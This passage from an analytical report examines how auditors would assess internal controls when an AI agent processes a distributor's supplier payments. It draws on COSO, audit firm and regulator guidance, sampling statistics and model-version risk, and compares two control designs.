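Sampling is harder to classify. Under COSO's definition, a controller who redoes 30 of the day's 400 matches isn't relying on the agent, even though nobody has redone the other 370. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article on IT controls by the audit firm BDO, attributes a stricter definition to COSO, under which a company relies on AI unless it has "sufficiently" redone or independently validated the work. COSO's own definition doesn't include that condition, but the distributor would be wise to plan for it, since an auditor is likely to ask about the 370.

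### What the audit firms add

KPMG recommends building approval points into an agent's workflow, sending exceptions to named people, and making someone accountable for each critical judgement. It also wants companies to treat agents as privileged users by giving them only the access they need and making sure people can trace and stop their actions.

PwC's advice deals more with conflicts that arise across several agents. Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, describe a technology company with agents in four separate systems. One agent handled sales, another recorded revenue, a third bought services from outside firms, and a fourth updated commissions. No agent had conflicting permissions, and every access review passed. But nobody checked the economics of a whole deal, and in 87 cases the company paid more in commission than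 the deal earned. The problem lasted nine months and was discovered only through a manual analysis of margins.

Acciarri and Sullivan don't name the company or provide its data, so the case is best treated as an illustration. It suggests that replacing the distributor's agent with four narrower agents might not satisfy an auditor. If one email can trigger all four, a false email can still lead to a payment without a person or an independent check stopping it. Acciarri and Sullivan therefore recommend assessing segregation across the whole transaction and including the software that coordinates the agents in the audit.

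They also suggest a practical test, which is to pick a transaction at random and ask the company to reconstruct it from beginning to end. For one of the distributor's $1,500 payments, staff would need to produce:

- the supplier's invoice, the order and the delivery record;
- the vendor record as it stood on the day of payment;
- the agent's instructions and model version at the time;
- any approval, the ledger entry and the bank's confirmation.

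Staff may struggle to prove that mailbox, ledger and bank records concern the same payment if each uses a different reference number. A shared reference number would solve this.

Both PwC and Deloitte want companies to monitor agents continuously, because an agent's behaviour can change between periodic tests. Deloitte suggests tracking, among other things, the percentage of outputs that people override. But if the distributor's controller rejected 2% of payments in January and 0.5% in June, the agent might have improved, or the controller might have stopped looking closely. The auditor would have to recheck some of the approved payments to find out which.

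BDO focuses more on IT general controls. It sees no need to add to the usual four categories of user access, program changes, computer operations and program development. But it says these controls may need to cover the model, its data feeds, the agent and the coordinating software as well as the accounting system.

According to BDO, an agent may be part of the accounting system, use its screens as a person would, or connect directly through a programming interface. An access review that covers only employees' logins could miss the direct connection, which may be the one that can change vendor records.

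### Does any of them accept detective controls alone?

COSO's guidance and the KPMG, PwC, BDO and Deloitte publications on AI do not mention compensating controls. None of them states whether checks after the event can make up for an agent's conflicting duties.

Most of the advice favours a mixture of control types. COSO tells companies to design preventive, detective and corrective controls for significant risks. For a system that reads invoices, it suggests human review of new invoice layouts and monthly sampling for accuracy. EY interprets COSO's guidance as moving control earlier, with real-time evidence of how AI affects decisions as well as checks on the final output.

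Crowe's *AI for ICFR* comes closest to accepting later checks. Crowe, another accounting firm, suggests direct human review before use for high-risk work, but says that exception-based oversight may suit structured, lower-risk work. The distributor's payments are structured, but an auditor is unlikely to consider them low-risk because anyone who fools the agent can steal the money. The distributor would have a better case for using later checks on routine ledger entries, which it can correct.

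### What regulators have said

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has mostly referred companies to existing rules. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025) reports that an SEC official named risk assessment and the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps as key safeguards. A year later, according to Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*, another official said that AI was changing too quickly for prescriptive guidance and suggested that companies use frameworks such as COSO's.

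In December 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on the "responsible use of super intelligence in financial reporting" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the SEC's new term for AI, and the legal standards haven't changed, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*.

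*美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), a Chinese news report by 观点新媒体, says Hohl wants companies to strengthen human review when they haven't fully established that a system is reliable. They may gradually reduce real-time checks of each output, but they can't remove human oversight. This seems to leave some room for checking outputs later, once a company has good evidence that its agent is reliable. It doesn't settle whether one agent may hold conflicting duties in the meantime.

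The distributor's auditor would apply a PCAOB standard, which the PCAOB has not yet adapted to AI agents. In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025), a member of the board said that it had fallen behind on technology. CalCPA, a professional body for accountants in California, says the PCAOB's recent amendments on technology-assisted analysis don't specifically cover AI. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting* reports that the PCAOB has encouraged comments on subjects including possible changes to audit standards because of AI.

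Other recent guidance concerns the AI tools that auditors use themselves. According to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board published the first of four non-binding guides on these tools in November 2026. The board has also proposed changes to its standards on audit evidence, which could eventually affect how auditors test a client's digital records.

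A brief search found no company filings that disclosed a material weakness involving AI, though some may exist. KPMG's review of material weaknesses reported for 2025 mentions AI as a reason small accounting teams were busy upgrading their systems. Perhaps few auditors have faced a case like the distributor's. According to *SEC Baş Muhasebecilik Ofisi, yapay zekada insan sorumluluğunu vurguladı*, a Turkish news report on Hohl's statement, companies still use AI mainly for tasks such as accounting research and document review, although some have begun using it in closing their books and in their internal controls.

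### The same invoice can get different answers

An auditor may need to test a fixed rule only once for each kind of transaction, but an agent needs repeated tests because it might reject a freight charge one day and accept an identical one the next. If it gets 5% of such charges wrong, a single test has a 95% chance of missing the problem. The auditor would need 59 correct results in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%.

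The auditor should use different invoices for these tests. Running one invoice 59 times would show whether the agent treats it consistently, but the agent could still get other invoices wrong.

COSO expects companies to use tolerance ranges more, setting acceptable levels for several measures, such as accuracy and data leakage, instead of a single pass or fail. The distributor would need to convert any such range into dollars. A 99% accuracy target would allow 1,000 wrong payments a year. At $1,500 each, those errors would total $1.5 million, above the $900,000 materiality threshold, unless other controls caught enough of them.

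The auditor can avoid some of this difficulty by testing controls that don't vary. For example, if a fixed program checks bank accounts against a list that staff have confirmed by telephone, an auditor who repeats the check should get the same result every time. The agent's error rate still matters, because it determines how many errors the other controls must catch.

### The model can change during the year

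Suppose the agent's vendor updates its model twice, so that the distributor uses one version for 100 working days, another for the next 100, and a third for the last 50. An auditor who spreads 60 test payments evenly over the year will test only 12 from the last version. If that version gets 10% of payments wrong, the auditor has a 28% chance of seeing no error among the 12. Taking all 60 from the last version would reduce that chance to about 0.2%, but the auditor would learn nothing about the earlier two.

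Before choosing a sample, the auditor therefore needs to know when the model changed. A company may not know this itself. KPMG asks how companies identify shifts in behaviour when their agents don't keep a record of changes.

In one of COSO's cases, a legal team used AI to find certain clauses in contracts. A vendor's update to the text-recognition software made the results worse. The team detected the problem through its quarterly monitoring and went back to the old version within 24 hours. Quarterly monitoring would be too slow for the distributor, whose agent could make 25,000 payments between checks.

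The distributor could test the agent with known errors, as it would test an AI reviewer. It could run these tests after every announced update, and also weekly in case the vendor changes something without notice. The contract should require the vendor to announce changes and let the distributor keep the old version until it finishes testing. If an update came in the last week of December, the auditor would still have little evidence of how the new version performs with real payments.

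If the tests reveal a fault, the company needs to examine its controls as well as correct the agent. KPMG advises companies to consider whether a problem that leads to a change in the AI also shows a deficiency in their controls. If the distributor discovers in June that the agent has been paying some invoices twice since January, the auditor will want to know why the other controls did not detect the duplicate payments for five months.

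### What a vendor's report leaves out

Companies often rely on a SOC 1 report for software they rent. In it, an independent auditor reports on the service provider's controls that are relevant to its customers' financial reporting, so each customer doesn't have to send its own auditor to inspect the provider.

KPMG warns that standard SOC 1 reports may not address all the risks of agents. Suppose the distributor's software company allows only authorised users to change vendor records, and its auditor reports that this control works. The distributor's agent is an authorised user, so if it enters a fraudster's bank account, the distributor loses money even though the control worked as described.

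KPMG therefore tells companies to check whether the report explicitly covers AI risks. They should also identify important subcontractors, such as a separate model supplier, and obtain their reports. Even then, the customer may not be able to see or control how the vendor governs and secures the model.

The conclusions in a SOC 1 report also depend on the customer operating certain controls. KPMG expects such controls, carried out by people, to become more important as vendors add AI to their software. Even if the distributor buys an agent to save its controller time, the controller might have to check the agent's output as one of the customer controls listed in the vendor's report.

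Other documents from the vendor don't fill the gap. SOC 2 reports cover areas such as security and confidentiality, and may support some IT general controls. AI certifications can help a company assess a vendor, but KPMG says they generally don't directly address the risks relevant to financial reporting. In any case, Hohl says management can't transfer its responsibility to a technology supplier.

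Some companies may not know which vendors to ask. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026) warns of "invisible AI" in everyday accounting software that influences financial reporting. An auditor would therefore want a list of the AI features the company has switched on, as well as the agents it bought deliberately.

### Two plans for the payables agent

Suppose the distributor is now a listed company that needs an *AS 2201* audit. Its auditor is most concerned that the agent will pay a fraudster's account, pay an invoice twice, or accept freight charges that the contract doesn't allow. The company is considering two plans.

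| | Monthly review | Two-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Edit vendor records, post invoices and send payments | Post invoices and propose payments, but not edit vendor records or use the bank login |
| Proposed controls | An instruction to verify new bank details; a review of payments above $10,000; a bank reconciliation that the agent prepares | Telephone checks of new bank details; a hold on every payment with a daily exception report; ten random payments a day; a comparison with suppliers' statements |
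| Who performs them | The controller, who also configures the agent | The warehouse manager makes the calls, the controller reviews payments, a clerk compares statements, and another manager configures the agent |
| Independence | Poor: the agent prepares the list and the reconciliation | Good: a fixed program produces the report, and suppliers send statements directly to the clerk |
| Precision | Misses any number of errors of $10,000 or less | Covers every payment, though some errors will get through |
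| Frequency | Monthly, after payment | Daily before payment, and monthly afterwards |
| Evidence | The controller's signature and the agent's notes | Call records, investigated exceptions, results of planted errors and a log of model versions |
| Likely conclusion | Material weakness | Could pass, depending on the agent's error rate |

The monthly review fails even if the controller performs it perfectly. Average-sized errors could together exceed materiality without any of them appearing on a list of payments above $10,000. The list might also be incomplete, because the agent wrote it. The auditor would probably find a design deficiency and, because $150 million a year passes through the agent, a material weakness.

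Under the two-day hold, a separate program sends payments to the bank, and only to accounts on the confirmed list. The agent still decides whether an invoice matches and records the result, so the company needs the other controls to compensate for that conflict. The auditor could test the plan in five steps:

1. Get a complete list of changed bank accounts from the accounting system and select 25. For each, check whom the warehouse manager called, and whether the number came from a source the agent couldn't edit. Then try to pay an unconfirmed account in a test copy of the system.
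2. Read the rules behind the exception report, find out who can change them, and confirm that the program ran every working day.
3. Put known errors into a test copy and count how many the report lists.
4. Repeat some of the controller's investigations using the original documents, and confirm that the controller was able to cancel bad payments before they went out.
5. Get some statements directly from suppliers and repeat the clerk's comparisons.

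Suppose the tests show that the exception report lists 80% of wrong payments and the controller recognises 77% of those as wrong. Together, the report and the controller's review stop about 62% of wrong payments, and the other 38% leave the account. If suppliers' statements later reveal half of those, about 19% of all wrong payments remain undetected.

For every 1% of payments that the agent gets wrong, the company puts $1.5 million a year at risk, of which about $288,000 would go undetected. Undetected errors would therefore reach the materiality threshold of $900,000 if the agent got about 3.1% of payments wrong, or about 1.6% without the suppliers' statements. Both percentages would halve if the auditor used a lower threshold of $450,000 to leave room for errors elsewhere in the accounts.

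The controller's time may run out before the agent's error rate reaches 3.1%. The daily hour covers four exceptions at ten minutes each and ten random payments at two minutes each. At a 3.1% error rate, the report would list about ten wrong payments a day, plus any false alarms. If the payments the controller doesn't get to stay on hold, suppliers have to wait. If the system releases them automatically after two days, errors will get through and the calculation no longer holds.

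Freight charges are a bigger problem. A supplier that wrongly charges for freight will record the same charge in its own books, so its statement won't reveal the error. The controller may also be worse at recognising such charges. Suppose the report still listed 80% of these errors, but the controller noticed only 31% of those listed, the rate for breaches of a rule in the emissions experiment. About 75% of the errors would then get through, and they would reach materiality if they affected 0.8% of payments.

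The ten random payments a day should give some idea of the true error rate, but the controller's count could understate it. Over a year, the controller would read 2,500 payments. If 0.8% had wrong freight charges, the sample would contain about 20 such payments, and a controller who noticed 31% of them would find only six. The auditor should therefore recheck part of the sample against the contracts.

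As a fairly easy improvement, someone other than the agent's administrator could list the suppliers whose prices include freight. A fixed program could then block separate freight charges from those suppliers until a person had checked them.

With that change, the auditor might conclude that the telephone checks and the confirmed list are an alternative control for redirected payments, and that no deficiency remains for that risk. For duplicate payments and wrong charges, the auditor would probably still find a deficiency, because the agent both approves and records invoices. But the other controls could keep that deficiency from being a material weakness if they had operated long enough to test and the agent's error rate had stayed low under every version of the model used that year.
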